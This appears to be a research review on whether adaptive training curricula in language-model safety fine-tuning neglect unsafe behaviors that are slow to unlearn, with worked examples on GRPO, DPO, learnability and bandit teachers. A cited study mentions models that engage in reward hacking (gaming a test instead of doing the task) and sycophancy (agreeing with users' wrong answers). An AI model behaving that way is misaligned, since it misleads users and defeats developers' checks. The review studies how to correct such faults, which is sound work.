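# Do learnability-driven curricula neglect unsafe behaviors that a model is slow to unlearn?

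## The question and the concepts it needs

A curriculum, in machine learning, is a rule that decides which training tasks or examples a model sees, how often and in what order. Many curricula adapt during training, giving more time to tasks on which the model is improving fastest, or on which it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because training on tasks that are already mastered or far too hard wastes computation. Researchers developed these rules on games, synthetic puzzles and mathematics, where the aim is to learn as much as possible as fast as possible. In safety training, developers want a model to unlearn harmful behaviors, meaning that it stops showing them as a result of training. They care about the behaviors that are slowest to unlearn as well as the quick ones, so a curriculum designed for speed may serve them badly.

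A hypothetical chatbot gives instructions for building weapons and agrees with users who say they will stop taking a prescribed medicine. It initially answers 60% of test prompts of each kind unsafely. Every 500 training prompts about weapons remove a third of the remaining unsafe answers, while every 500 about medicine lower the unsafe rate by one percentage point. A first round of 1,000 prompts, split evenly, brings the rates to 40% and 59%. A curriculum that then divides each round in proportion to how much each unsafe rate last fell per prompt assigns 952 of the next 1,000 prompts to weapons and 48 to medicine. After four rounds, the unsafe rates are 4% and 58%. Splitting every round evenly would have brought them to 12% and 56%.

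The curriculum has a lower average unsafe rate than an even split, 31% against 34%, but its unsafe rate on medicine is two points higher. The gap is small because the medical behavior responds weakly to training, so getting fewer prompts makes little difference to it. The gap is also temporary, because as unsafe answers about weapons disappear, the gains from correcting them shrink too, and from the seventh round the curriculum gives medicine the larger share of prompts. By the thirteenth round, the unsafe rate on medicine is lower than it would have been under an even split.

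That recovery depends on exact measurement and a long training run. In the second round, the true gain on medicine is a tenth of a percentage point, but an estimate from 48 prompts with one answer each has a standard error of about seven points. A curriculum could easily measure the gain as zero and drop the task. If a developer is satisfied with the average and stops after round four, medicine will still be behind.

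Real behaviors do respond differently to the same training. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately gave 108 open models a fault, then applied seven methods that train a model to agree with itself across samples or phrasings. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking (gaming a test instead of doing the task) in 80% of runs. No method reduced sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's wrong answer) in more than 42% of runs. Each model had only one fault and there was no curriculum, so the result supports only the premise of the chatbot example, that one kind of training can correct one unsafe behavior and leave another unchanged or worse.

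### How training turns answers into corrections

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned language from a large body of text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual sequence. Developers first train the model on good example answers. They then collect human comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a reward model to those comparisons, and finally use reinforcement learning to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In this last stage, the model trains on its own answers. It answers each prompt several times, and each answer, or rollout, receives a reward. The simplest safety reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one.

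The safe rate p of a prompt is the share of the model's sampled responses that a judge rates safe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the underlying quantity as the probability that the model generates a safe response to that prompt. A trainer can only estimate this probability. If three of eight rollouts are safe, the estimate is 0.375. If none are safe, the estimate is 0, but a prompt with a 0.05 probability of a safe response produces that result about two times in three.

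Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method in most of the experiments on this question, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It samples a group of rollouts for one prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight rollouts are safe, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each safe rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each unsafe one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one is safe, its advantage rises to +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation increases advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. A rare safe answer is therefore strongly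 reinforced when it appears.

When no answer in the group is safe, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt adds nothing to the correction. The same happens when all the answers are safe, which is harmless. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both safe and unsafe answers as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the chance that a single rollout is safe. With eight rollouts, that is 99% at p = 0.5, 34% at p = 0.05 and 8% at p = 0.01.

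Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, needs no rollouts during training. It uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For a single pair the loss, the number that training tries to lower, is:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π_ref is the probability under a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model that training started from. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from the reference. At the first step the two models are identical, so the term in brackets is zero and the loss is 0.69.

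Now suppose the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to give the unsafe response as the safe one, and training cuts that to ten times. The bracket becomes log 100, or 4.6, and with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.49, even though the model still favors the unsafe response ten to one. The DPO loss can therefore improve without a matching improvement in the safe rate, which can be measured only by sampling. DPO does have one advantage for stubborn behavior, because the data supplies the safe response even if the model has never produced it.

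### Learning progress and learnability

Learning progress is the change in a model's performance on a task per unit of training on it. Papers measure performance differently. Graves, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks*, measured the fall in loss and divided it by the time needed to process the sample. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*, used the recent change in the probability of success. For safety training, the natural choice is the change in the safe rate.

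Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the current success rate on a prompt. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, use it to select mathematics questions for reinforcement learning. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and is zero at both ends. It describes a mixture of success and failure at one moment and contains no information about change. Five invented behaviors show how far the two measures can part:

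| Behavior | Safe rate before | Safe rate now | Learning progress | Learnability now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly corrected | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Nearly solved | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Slowly corrected | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Stuck at an even mix | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Never safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt can stay in the fourth row indefinitely. Foster and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether a coin just landed heads or tails. The model will be right half the time, so learnability is at its maximum even though there is nothing to learn. Kanitscheider and colleagues found a similar problem in the video game Minecraft. Their agent could collect jungle planks only if it started in a jungle, which happened in 20% of games, so its success rate could never exceed 20%. In safety training, a judge that rates borderline answers more or less at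 random would have the same effect.

Foster and colleagues still give a mathematical reason to look for high learnability. They show that, for several common training methods and under some assumptions, the expected improvement from one update has an upper bound proportional to learnability. An update on questions with low learnability therefore can't be expected to improve the model much, but high learnability doesn't guarantee improvement. When they gave highly learnable questions to a model that had already had heavy reinforcement learning, its performance barely rose. For GRPO, the bound doesn't depend on learnability as long as learnability is above zero, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

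*PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in training language models on several tasks at once. The average size of the advantages on a task indicates how large an update it can cause, and the recent trend in its rewards indicates whether such updates are helping. A curriculum that uses only the first can give too much training to tasks whose rewards vary widely but are not improving, and too little to tasks with moderate advantages and steady gains. PAC's curriculum combines the two, and on reasoning tasks it reached higher final averages than random sampling or advantage-based curricula.

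A curriculum that follows progress would therefore shift training away from any behavior that has stopped improving, whatever its safe rate. One based on learnability would still train on a behavior whose safe rate is stuck near 0.5, but would train little on a behavior stuck near zero.

In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) list three conditions that together make it best to train on the task with the fastest progress: all tasks matter equally, training on one task has no immediate effect on the others, and it does not change how much the model can gain from later training. Safety training is likely to break all three. A rare answer that helps someone build a weapon may matter more than many rude ones, and developers can allow for that by weighting each behavior's progress by its importance. Effects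 between tasks are harder to allow for. Training on weapon prompts might also improve the model's answers to medical prompts, in which case the curriculum neglects medicine less than its prompt counts suggest, or it might make those answers worse.

### Three kinds of stubborn behavior

An entrenched behavior is one that declines slowly, or not at all, under training that corrects other unsafe behaviors. This can happen in at least three ways, and a curriculum contributes to a different degree in each.

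A behavior is *slow but responsive* if the model gives some safe answers and its safe rate rises with training, but by less per prompt than for other behaviors. The medicine fault in the example is one such behavior. More budget would correct it further, so a curriculum that moves the budget elsewhere directly causes some of the remaining unsafe answers.

*Never sampled safe* means that the safe rate, p, is so close to zero that the rollouts contain no safe answer. Chen and colleagues found that half of their groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same failure outside safety, in which every attempt at a task failed, so the training signal was zero and the reward stayed flat. If p is exactly zero, splitting the budget evenly does no better than a curriculum. But if p is 0.01, fifty visits of eight rollouts each have a 98% chance of producing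 at least one safe answer, while a curriculum that stops after the first few visits will probably never sample one.

*Safe samples but no improvement.* Some rollouts are safe and receive positive advantages, yet the safe rate does not change. More of the same training would not help in such cases, whichever rule allocates it. The clearest evidence that they can occur comes from mathematics. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) studied problems that a model initially solved less than 10% of the time. For the smallest of their three models, 26% of these problems improved with training, 30% did not improve despite correct rollouts, and 24% never had a correct rollout. The rest did not fall consistently into one group over three training runs. These shares don't measure how common each kind is among unsafe behaviors, but they give reason to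 doubt that occasional safe answers are enough for improvement.

Early in a run, the three can be impossible to tell apart. When the safe rate is near 0.1, even 200 rollouts before training and 200 after give a standard error of about 0.03 on the difference, which is larger than the slowly corrected behavior's gain in the table. Pappalardo and colleagues point out that when two tasks have shown no progress yet, past progress gives no reason to prefer either, even if only one would respond to training. Many curricula include some random sampling for this reason.

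### The experiment that would settle it

The direct test trains two copies of a model that has several known unsafe behaviors, one with the curriculum and one with uniform sampling, which draws every behavior equally often. Both copies get the same budget, and the rollouts that the curriculum uses to measure progress or learnability count towards it. The experimenter measures the remaining unsafe rate for each behavior on prompts that neither copy saw in training. A higher unsafe rate under the curriculum than under uniform sampling, for the behaviors that respond slowest, would confirm the worry. The test has to be repeated at several budgets, because in the chatbot example the answer at round four is the opposite of the answer at round thirteen.

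An average over behaviors cannot replace these separate figures, because the curriculum can have a better average but a worse result on the worst behavior. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describe the same issue in mathematics, where frequent or easy problems can dominate the average while errors persist on the hard ones. They instead minimize the loss of the worst-performing group. They group problems by difficulty, but a safety trainer could group them by behavior.

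Kanitscheider and colleagues reported separate success rates for individual Minecraft items under each training scheme, which is roughly the form of evidence this question needs. Agents trained with their best progress-based curriculum learned to obtain every item that agents trained with uniform sampling did, and some others. This is evidence against the worry about neglect, but only for tasks like theirs, in which easy items are often tools for getting harder ones. It is far from clear that learning to refuse help with weapons helps a model learn to contradict a patient about medicine.

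Uniform sampling is not a neutral standard either. Graves and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to beat and suspected that the tasks with the fastest progress dominate the updates even when examples are split evenly. If they are right, the two copies could end with the same unsafe rates on the stubborn behaviors because training neglected those behaviors in both. A third copy, trained mostly on whichever behavior is currently worst, would help show whether this had happened. If it ends with less of the stubborn behavior than the other two, too little of their training budget went to that behavior. Otherwise, the obstacle lies in the training signal or in the model.

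No published experiment appears to have made this full comparison for unsafe behaviors. The evidence comes from studies that test curricula on tasks unrelated to safety and from safety studies that measure only some of the relevant quantities.

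## Teachers that choose the task with the fastest progress

The rule of training wherever progress is fastest began as a theory of artificial curiosity. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, described a program that explores an environment while its world model learns to predict the result of each action. An earlier version rewarded the program whenever the world model predicted badly, which steered it towards things the world model had yet to learn, but also towards random events it could never learn to predict. The 1991 version rewarded the expected improvement in the world model's predictions. In an artificial world of 100 states with partly random reactions, the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times as fast as under random exploration.

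Schmidhuber deliberately designed the program to spend little training time on parts of the world that it already predicted well or where it could expect no further improvement. This neglect is harmless for random events, because there is nothing to learn from them. An unsafe behavior that has stopped improving produces the same signal as a random event, but it still does harm.

Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, gave the rule to a robot on a baby's play mat. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones and avoided those in which it could learn nothing. The researchers averaged its errors over many experiences when measuring progress, because a change in error from just before to just after a single experience can be due to chance. They also compared errors only within situations of the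 same kind, because otherwise a robot that switched from an activity with high error to one with low error would appear to have improved.

A safety curriculum can easily get this grouping wrong. Suppose a category called "medical advice" contains many prompts that training corrects quickly and a few that it barely affects. The category shows good progress until the quick prompts have been corrected. Progress then falls close to zero and the curriculum switches to other categories, although the remaining prompts still draw unsafe answers.

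*What is intrinsic motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) gives a formal typology of the possible computational versions of curiosity. Ten years later, two groups used learning progress to choose training tasks for neural networks.

### One step of the bandit

Graves and colleagues treat the choice of the next task as a multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Each task is a machine, and its payout is the learning progress from one batch of training. The payouts change as the network learns, so the algorithm has to keep trying machines that paid badly before. Each step of training runs as follows:

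1. Draw a task from the current probabilities, and a batch of examples from that task alone.
2. Train the network on the batch and compute the learning progress.
3. Divide the progress by the time needed to process the batch.
4. Rescale the result to a reward between −1 and 1.
5. Use the reward to update the task's weight, and recompute the probabilities.

The simplest measure of progress in their paper is *prediction gain*:

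prediction gain = L(x, θ) − L(x, θ′)

L is the loss, x is the batch, and θ and θ′ are the network's parameters before and after training on it. Prediction gain takes little compute, but it tends to overestimate progress, because a network usually improves on the batch it has just trained on, even if it does no better on the rest of the task. Graves and colleagues show that the expected prediction gain is the true expected progress plus a term that grows with the variance of the gradients, which are the parameter adjustments computed from individual examples. Between two tasks with equal true progress, the curriculum therefore favors the one whose gradients vary more from example to example.

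*Self prediction gain* removes this bias by measuring the loss on a second batch x′ from the same task:

self prediction gain = L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′)

Self prediction gain is noisier than prediction gain because it depends on two random batches. The difference could matter for safety training. A model that learned to refuse only the exact prompts in its training data would have a high prediction gain but a self prediction gain near zero.

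Dividing progress by processing time gives a rate. Graves and colleagues measured time as the length of the longest input sequence in the batch. An unsafe behavior that appears only late in long conversations would score poorly on this measure. If its conversations are eight times as long as those for other behaviors, a batch of them has to produce eight times the improvement to get the same reward.

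The rescaling maps rewards below the 20th percentile of past rewards to −1, rewards above the 80th percentile to 1, and those in between linearly from −1 to 1. This keeps the size of the rewards stable as learning slows, but it removes information about slow tasks. If a curriculum has sampled ten behaviors equally often and one has improved more slowly than all the others, that behavior's gains make up the lowest tenth of the history. Each of those gains therefore becomes −1, the same reward the behavior would have received if it had not improved at all.

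The last step uses an algorithm called Exp3.S, which gives task i the probability

probability of task i = (1 − ε) × e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j) + ε/N

where w_i is the task's weight and N is the number of tasks. The term ε/N is a sampling floor, a minimum probability with which the algorithm draws every task, whatever its progress. Graves and colleagues set ε to 0.05, so a task at the floor gets 5% of what it would get under uniform sampling. With 20 tasks, that is one batch in 400.

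Exp3.S also compensates for drawing some tasks rarely by dividing each reward by the probability of drawing the task. It then multiplies the result by a step size, which was 0.001 in these experiments. With 20 tasks, a reward of 1 adds 0.4 to the weight w of a task at the floor, which raises e^w by about half. The same reward adds only 0.002 to the weight of a task that the algorithm draws half the time. The algorithm can therefore return quickly to a neglected task once the task starts to show progress. However, a reward of −1 lowers the weight by just as much, and until the task shows progress, it depends on the floor to be drawn.

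### Results on three curricula

The first curriculum tested whether the progress signals steer training towards structure rather than noise. Graves and colleagues generated text from 11 statistical models of the King James Bible, ranging from random characters to sequences with a good deal of structure. The loss-based signals, including both prediction gains, moved training towards the more structured text, though slowly and with some uncertainty. The curriculum could not have made learning more efficient, since the fastest way to learn the most structured source was to train on it from the start.

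In the second, a network had to copy a sequence of random bits a given number of times. The sequence length and the number of repeats each ranged from 1 to 13, which made 169 tasks, and the aim was to solve the hardest. Networks trained only on that task learned nothing. Training with either prediction gain was somewhat faster than with uniform sampling, and a signal based on growth in the network's complexity cut the time by about half. Two cruder signals based on a gradient approximation did much worse than uniform sampling, which doesn't estimate progress at all.

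While the best curriculum concentrated on a few copying tasks, the loss also fell on many of the others, so the network never had to visit all 169. A curriculum can rarely visit a task without neglecting it, if the task has enough in common with those the network trains on more often. Copying a sequence of five bits, for example, is a lot like copying six.

The third curriculum was bAbI, a set of 20 synthetic question-answering tasks. A network completed a task when it answered fewer than 5% of the questions wrong. Networks trained with prediction gain completed more tasks than those trained with uniform sampling, and did so faster. Self prediction gain had a smaller advantage. With prediction gain, training concentrated on Path Finding, one of the hardest tasks, until the network solved it. This is direct evidence that a progress-based curriculum doesn't have to neglect hard tasks. It neglects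 tasks on which the network improves slowly, and a network can improve quickly on a hard task once it has the skills the task requires.

### Why forgotten tasks come back

Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) proposed a similar scheme the same year in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*. The important difference is that their teacher algorithm tracks the slope of each task's learning curve and trains the student network on tasks with the largest *absolute* slope, whether the score is rising or falling.

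Teachers can use the absolute value of the slope to counter forgetting. When most of the training moves to a new task, performance on an old one may decline. A rule that follows signed progress would then choose the old task even less often, because its progress is negative. With the absolute slope, a behavior whose unsafe rate climbs from 5% back to 15% gets the same priority as one whose rate falls from 80% to 70%. Taking the absolute value improved almost all of the teacher algorithms that Matiisen and colleagues tried.

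How fast a teacher can react to forgetting depends on when it measures each task's score. In the reinforcement learning version, the teacher learns a task's score only by training on that task, so a decline can go undetected until a random draw selects the task again. In the supervised learning version, it tests every task on a separate validation set after each training step. Regularly testing every unsafe behavior would likewise detect forgetting sooner in safety training, but it would require extra rollouts.

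The teacher can use the slopes to choose a task in two ways. It can pick the task with the largest slope 90% of the time and a random task the other 10%. Or it can sample from a Boltzmann distribution, in which each task's probability is proportional to e^(slope/τ). A low temperature τ puts nearly all the training on the task with the largest slope, while a high one spreads it across tasks. As all the curves flatten, the slopes approach zero and the Boltzmann rule returns to uniform sampling.

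Matiisen and colleagues tested the teachers on adding numbers of up to nine digits. When a single setting controlled the length of both numbers, teachers using the absolute slope reached 99% accuracy sooner than the best hand-designed curriculum. When the two lengths varied separately, the hand-designed curriculum was hard to beat and uniform sampling was competitive. In Minecraft mazes, the teacher matched a hand-designed curriculum. Agents trained only on the final maze made no progress, and those trained with uniform sampling progressed slowly. The maze comparison is weak evidence because it uses three runs per method and leaves out some that failed.

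None of this helps a behavior that has never improved. Its slope is zero, and so is the absolute value of its slope.

### A slow behavior and a late one

A small example separates the effect of slow progress from the effect of no initial progress. Two unsafe behaviors, A and B, both start at an unsafe rate of 0.8. One unit of training, such as a fixed batch of prompts, cuts A's current unsafe rate by 10% and B's by 1%. A curriculum measures progress exactly and always trains the behavior that would improve more.

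The first unit would lower A's unsafe rate by 0.08 and B's by only 0.008, so A gets it. A's gains shrink as its unsafe rate falls, but they drop below B's only after 22 units. From then on, B gets about ten units for each one A gets. The table compares the resulting unsafe rates with those under an even split.

| Total units | A, fastest progress | A, even split | B, fastest progress | B, even split |
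|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.04 | under 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

At 50 units, the two columns for each behavior match because both rules have given each behavior 25 units. The slow behavior is deferred, like medicine in the chatbot example, and it ends with a higher unsafe rate than under an even split only if the budget runs out before 50 units. With 100 units, the quick behavior ends with a higher unsafe rate than under an even split.

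The curriculum also gives the lowest possible average unsafe rate at every budget. This holds whenever each behavior's gains shrink with training and training on one behavior does not affect another. *The Curious U*, a review of theories of curiosity, notes that researchers first proposed learning progress as a practical shortcut and only later showed that it was optimal under specific assumptions, which hold in this example.

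These teachers fail on behavior C. It also starts at 0.8, but its first 20 units of training have no visible effect. For example, the model may have to learn to recognize a kind of request before any of its answers change. After that, each unit cuts C's unsafe rate by 10%, as for A. Because C's measured progress is zero, the curriculum never trains it while A or B is improving at all, and so never detects that C would respond to training.

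A sampling floor guarantees C some training. Suppose the curriculum makes one draw in ten at random, so that each of the three behaviors is chosen with a probability of at least 0.1/3. C then gets one unit of training every 30 steps on average, and needs about 600 steps to collect 20 units, compared with 60 steps under an even split. After 100 steps with the floor, C has had about three units and its unsafe rate is still 0.8, while an even split has reduced it to 0.20. The average unsafe rate over the three behaviors is 0.41 with the curriculum and 0.27 with an even split. The curriculum is now worse even on this average, which no other method could improve on when only A and B were present.

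A larger floor would help, but it would slow the curriculum. To give C its 20 units within 200 steps, the curriculum would have to draw tasks at random 30% of the time. The estimate of 600 steps may also be too low, because it assumes that the effects of C's training accumulate however far apart the units are. If training on A and B undoes some of that hidden progress, one unit every 30 steps may never be enough.

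These methods generally have to spend time searching for tasks on which the learner can make progress. In *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020) describe this problem for simulated robots that train on a continuous range of obstacle courses, many of them trivial or impossible. Their standard teacher first samples courses at random, then favors regions of the range where progress is high while still choosing some courses at random. To shorten the search, they reuse records from earlier robots. After a new robot takes a short test, the teacher finds a similar earlier robot that ended up performing well and trains the new one in the regions where the earlier one made progress.

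A company that trains one model after another could do the same with unsafe behaviors. If an earlier curriculum had kept C for long enough, the record would show that C eventually responds to training. But the method of Portelas and colleagues keeps only regions where progress exceeded a threshold. If the earlier curriculum had dropped C after a few units, the record would contain no progress on C, and the reused part of the next curriculum would omit C too.

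### Mastery instead of progress

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) showed that progress-based teachers can waste most of the learner's training in practice. The paper describes an easy task and a harder one that the learner cannot begin to learn without some progress on the easy one. At the start, the learner is making no progress on either task, so the teacher spends half of the training on the harder task, where it has no effect. Later, the learner has nearly mastered the easy task, but its score there is still rising slowly and it has made no progress on the harder task, so the teacher keeps almost all the training on the easy one.

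They measured both effects in a grid-world game with three tasks. In the first, the agent had to open a locked door. In the second, it had to fetch a box from behind a locked door, and in the third, a ball also blocked the door. Early in the run, the agent earned no reward even for opening the door, yet 66% of its training went to the two harder tasks. Around step 500,000, it had learned the two easier tasks but still spent 90% of its training on them.

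Their alternative uses a *mastering rate*, which places the learner's recent average score between the lowest and highest averages possible on the task:

mastering rate = (recent average − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The designer also has to specify which tasks should come before which. The teacher then gives each task an amount of attention equal to the product of three terms:

- the lowest mastering rate among the task's prerequisites, raised to the sixth power
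- 0.6 × (1 − the task's own mastering rate) + 0.4 × its absolute progress, relative to the fastest task
- 1 − the lowest mastering rate among the tasks that directly follow it

A task therefore gets little attention before the learner has mastered its prerequisites or after the learner has mastered the tasks that come next. The teacher also moves some of each task's attention to its neighbors in the order, then samples tasks in proportion to the attention they end up with.

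Willems and colleagues compared this mastering-rate teacher with an improved progress-based one, training ten agents with each. On the three largest versions in a set of six tasks about finding a key and picking up a ball, the median agent trained by the progress-based teacher scored close to zero after 10 million steps. At least three quarters of the agents trained by the mastering-rate teacher scored above 0.8 on those versions after 6 million steps. On a second set of six tasks, no agent trained by the progress-based teacher scored above zero on any task.

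These failures happened even though the progress-based teacher made 10% of its draws at random, which guaranteed each of the six tasks about 1.7% of the training.

The mastering-rate teacher had the advantage of knowing the order of the tasks, but unsafe behaviors seldom come with an order. Without one, the first and third terms are both 1, leaving only the middle term. If the score is the safe rate, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, the mastering rate equals the safe rate.

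For the three behaviors in the example, the middle term starts at 0.88 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.48 for C. C gets about a quarter of the training from the first step and reaches its 20 units in about 70 steps, instead of 600. The improvement comes entirely from the part of the formula that gives more weight to behaviors further from mastery, regardless of progress. Safety methods that train on the worst cases take this idea further. However, a behavior that can never improve would also keep about a quarter of the training for the whole run.

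The experiments of Willems and colleagues don't show how well this reduced version would work, because the new teacher had an order of tasks in every comparison. That information may account for much of its success.

### Noisy measurements

As in the chatbot example, measurement error can be far larger than the gains on a slow behavior. With 50 rollouts before and 50 after a unit of training on B, the standard error is ten times the true gain, so a single comparison would show no improvement or a decline almost half the time.

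The usual remedy is to average over a longer period. Oudeyer and colleagues compared the average of recent errors with the average about 15 experiences earlier. One algorithm by Matiisen and colleagues fits a line to the last ten scores on each task and uses its slope. Another trains on the same task several times in a row before estimating the slope, which they point out wastes training when the model is clearly not improving on that task.

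Rules that use the absolute slope count random changes in either direction as progress. Behavior C's safe rate stays at 0.2 for its first 20 units, but with 50 rollouts per measurement, two successive estimates differ by 0.06 on average, nearly as much as A's true gain from its first unit. A teacher that compared single measurements would therefore keep training C by accident. Fitting a line through ten scores is more accurate, but it reduces C's apparent progress to about 0.005 per unit, which is less than B's true gain, so C would lose the training it got because of noise.

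This protection depends on learnability, p(1 − p), which determines how much estimates of the safe rate p vary. Other curricula deliberately use learnability to select prompts. If the model never answers safely, every estimate is zero, so there is no noise that could look like progress, and only the sampling floor keeps the behavior in training.

Averaging also delays detection of real progress. If C is sampled with the floor probability of 0.1/3, collecting ten new scores takes about 300 steps. A curriculum that fits a line through the last ten scores could therefore respond slowly when C starts to improve, even though C would then be the most rewarding behavior to train.

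### Learning progress in language-model training

Bandit curricula have since moved to the reinforcement learning of language models, where the arms are usually subject domains or individual problems. PAC, which combines the size of the advantages with the recent trend in rewards, is one example. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes another, which chooses among several reasoning domains. The curriculum keeps a running value for each domain and updates it after training there:

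new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × latest signal

α sets how quickly old evidence fades. The curriculum adds an exploration bonus to each value and then draws a domain from a Boltzmann distribution. The paper deliberately sets the temperature high, at 0.85, so that the curriculum returns to domains whose value dipped early instead of starving them. Its designers evidently regarded neglect as a real risk in language-model training too.

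The amount of training a slow behavior gets can depend heavily on the temperature. If the values were the gains that A and B make from their first unit, 0.08 and 0.008, a temperature of 0.85 without the bonus would give A 52% of the training and B 48%. At 0.0004, the temperature that Matiisen and colleagues used for addition, A would get almost all of it. The two systems measure their values on different scales, so these temperatures aren't directly comparable. A temperature that splits the training almost evenly also gives up most of the speed that a progress-based curriculum offers.

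*Transferability for General Reasoning* also criticizes earlier bandit curricula for favoring domains where the model is currently improving without considering whether training there helps in other domains. Its own signal is meant to measure that transfer, which could help or hurt safety. If practice in contradicting users about arithmetic also helped a model contradict patients about medicine, a transfer signal would favor that practice even when the model was slow to improve at it. But if correcting a slow-to-change behavior helped nothing else, that behavior would get even less training than under a rule based on progress alone.

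What counts as improvement depends on the objective. *Actor-Curator* (2026) uses a bandit to select individual problems for language-model training, aiming to maximize the expected reward over a fixed evaluation distribution. Under this objective, the value of correcting a behavior depends on how often it comes up. If B's prompts made up 2% of the evaluation distribution and a safe answer earned a reward of 1, correcting B completely would raise the average reward by only 0.016. Lowering the unsafe rate on all the other prompts by two percentage points would raise it more. A developer who considers B especially dangerous would have to give its prompts more weight in the evaluation distribution before training starts.

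## Choosing reinforcement learning prompts by mixed success and failure

A progress-based curriculum has to measure a model's performance at two moments and compare them, which is hard when a task improves slowly. Learnability, p(1 − p), needs only one measurement, so it is more practical for choosing among thousands of individual prompts. Each training step of LILO, the method of Foster and colleagues, begins by assembling a batch:

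1. Draw a pool of questions at random, usually four times as many as the batch needs.
2. Sample eight answers to each question and estimate p as the share that are correct.
3. Compute the estimated learnability of each question.
4. Train on the quarter of the pool with the highest values.

A question that the model answers correctly in one of eight attempts has an estimated learnability of 0.11, less than half the maximum. LILO does not store these estimates. At the next step, it draws a new pool of questions and estimates their learnability with the updated model.

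Foster and colleagues added LILO to the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and VinePPO, and trained models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. PPO uses a second network to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct, while VinePPO makes the same estimate by sampling several continuations.

| Algorithm | Training questions | Test accuracy without LILO | Test accuracy with LILO | Speed-up in steps |
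|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH (competition problems) | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5× |
| PPO | GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9× |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2× |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3× |
| GRPO | ORZ57K (a mixed collection) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5× |

The speed-up compares how many steps each version took to reach the best accuracy of the original algorithm. It leaves out the time spent generating the answers that LILO discards. With PPO, the model generated about four times as many answers per step, but generating them was fast compared with training on them, so a step took 280 seconds instead of 220.

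On MATH, LILO also moved gradually from questions with short reference solutions to questions with longer ones, although it had no access to the solutions. Hard questions therefore entered the training as the model became able to solve them some of the time.

### The argument for the middle

Like GRPO, PPO and VinePPO can learn nothing from questions with zero learnability. They calculate the advantage of a token (a word or piece of a word) as the change it makes to the estimated chance of success. When no continuation can succeed, an accurate estimate is zero before and after every token, so every advantage is zero.

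Foster and colleagues extend the argument to questions with low learnability. After a small update, the expected reward J improves by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of its gradient. That squared length has an upper limit:

‖∇J‖² ≤ E[‖Σ ∇ log π‖²] × p(1 − p)

The first factor on the right measures how strongly the probabilities of the sampled answers respond to changes in the model's parameters. If this factor is about the same for every question, the limit rises and falls with learnability.

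The proof assumes that the reward arrives only at the end of an answer and that the alignment between two tokens' gradients is uncorrelated with the product of their advantages. Foster and colleagues checked these and related assumptions on two datasets and found no correlation larger than 0.05. The correlation between learnability and the squared gradient ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 on GSM8K and from 0.31 to 0.71 on MATH, depending on the algorithm. Learnability is therefore a useful but imprecise guide to the size of an update.

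For GRPO, this limit does not depend on learnability, but *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) derives one that does. If the size of each token's gradient is bounded, the size of GRPO's expected gradient is at most proportional to √(p(1 − p)). At p = 0.01, this limit is a fifth of its value at p = 0.5.

Both arguments apply only to the next update. Raising a success rate from 0.01 to 0.05 adds little reward immediately, but it makes later training on that prompt much more productive. A developer who eventually has to correct an unsafe behavior should count that benefit, which learnability doesn't measure.

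### How rarely hard prompts produce mixed groups

GRPO needs mixed groups, which contain both successes and failures. All G rollouts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so the chance of a mixed group is what remains:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

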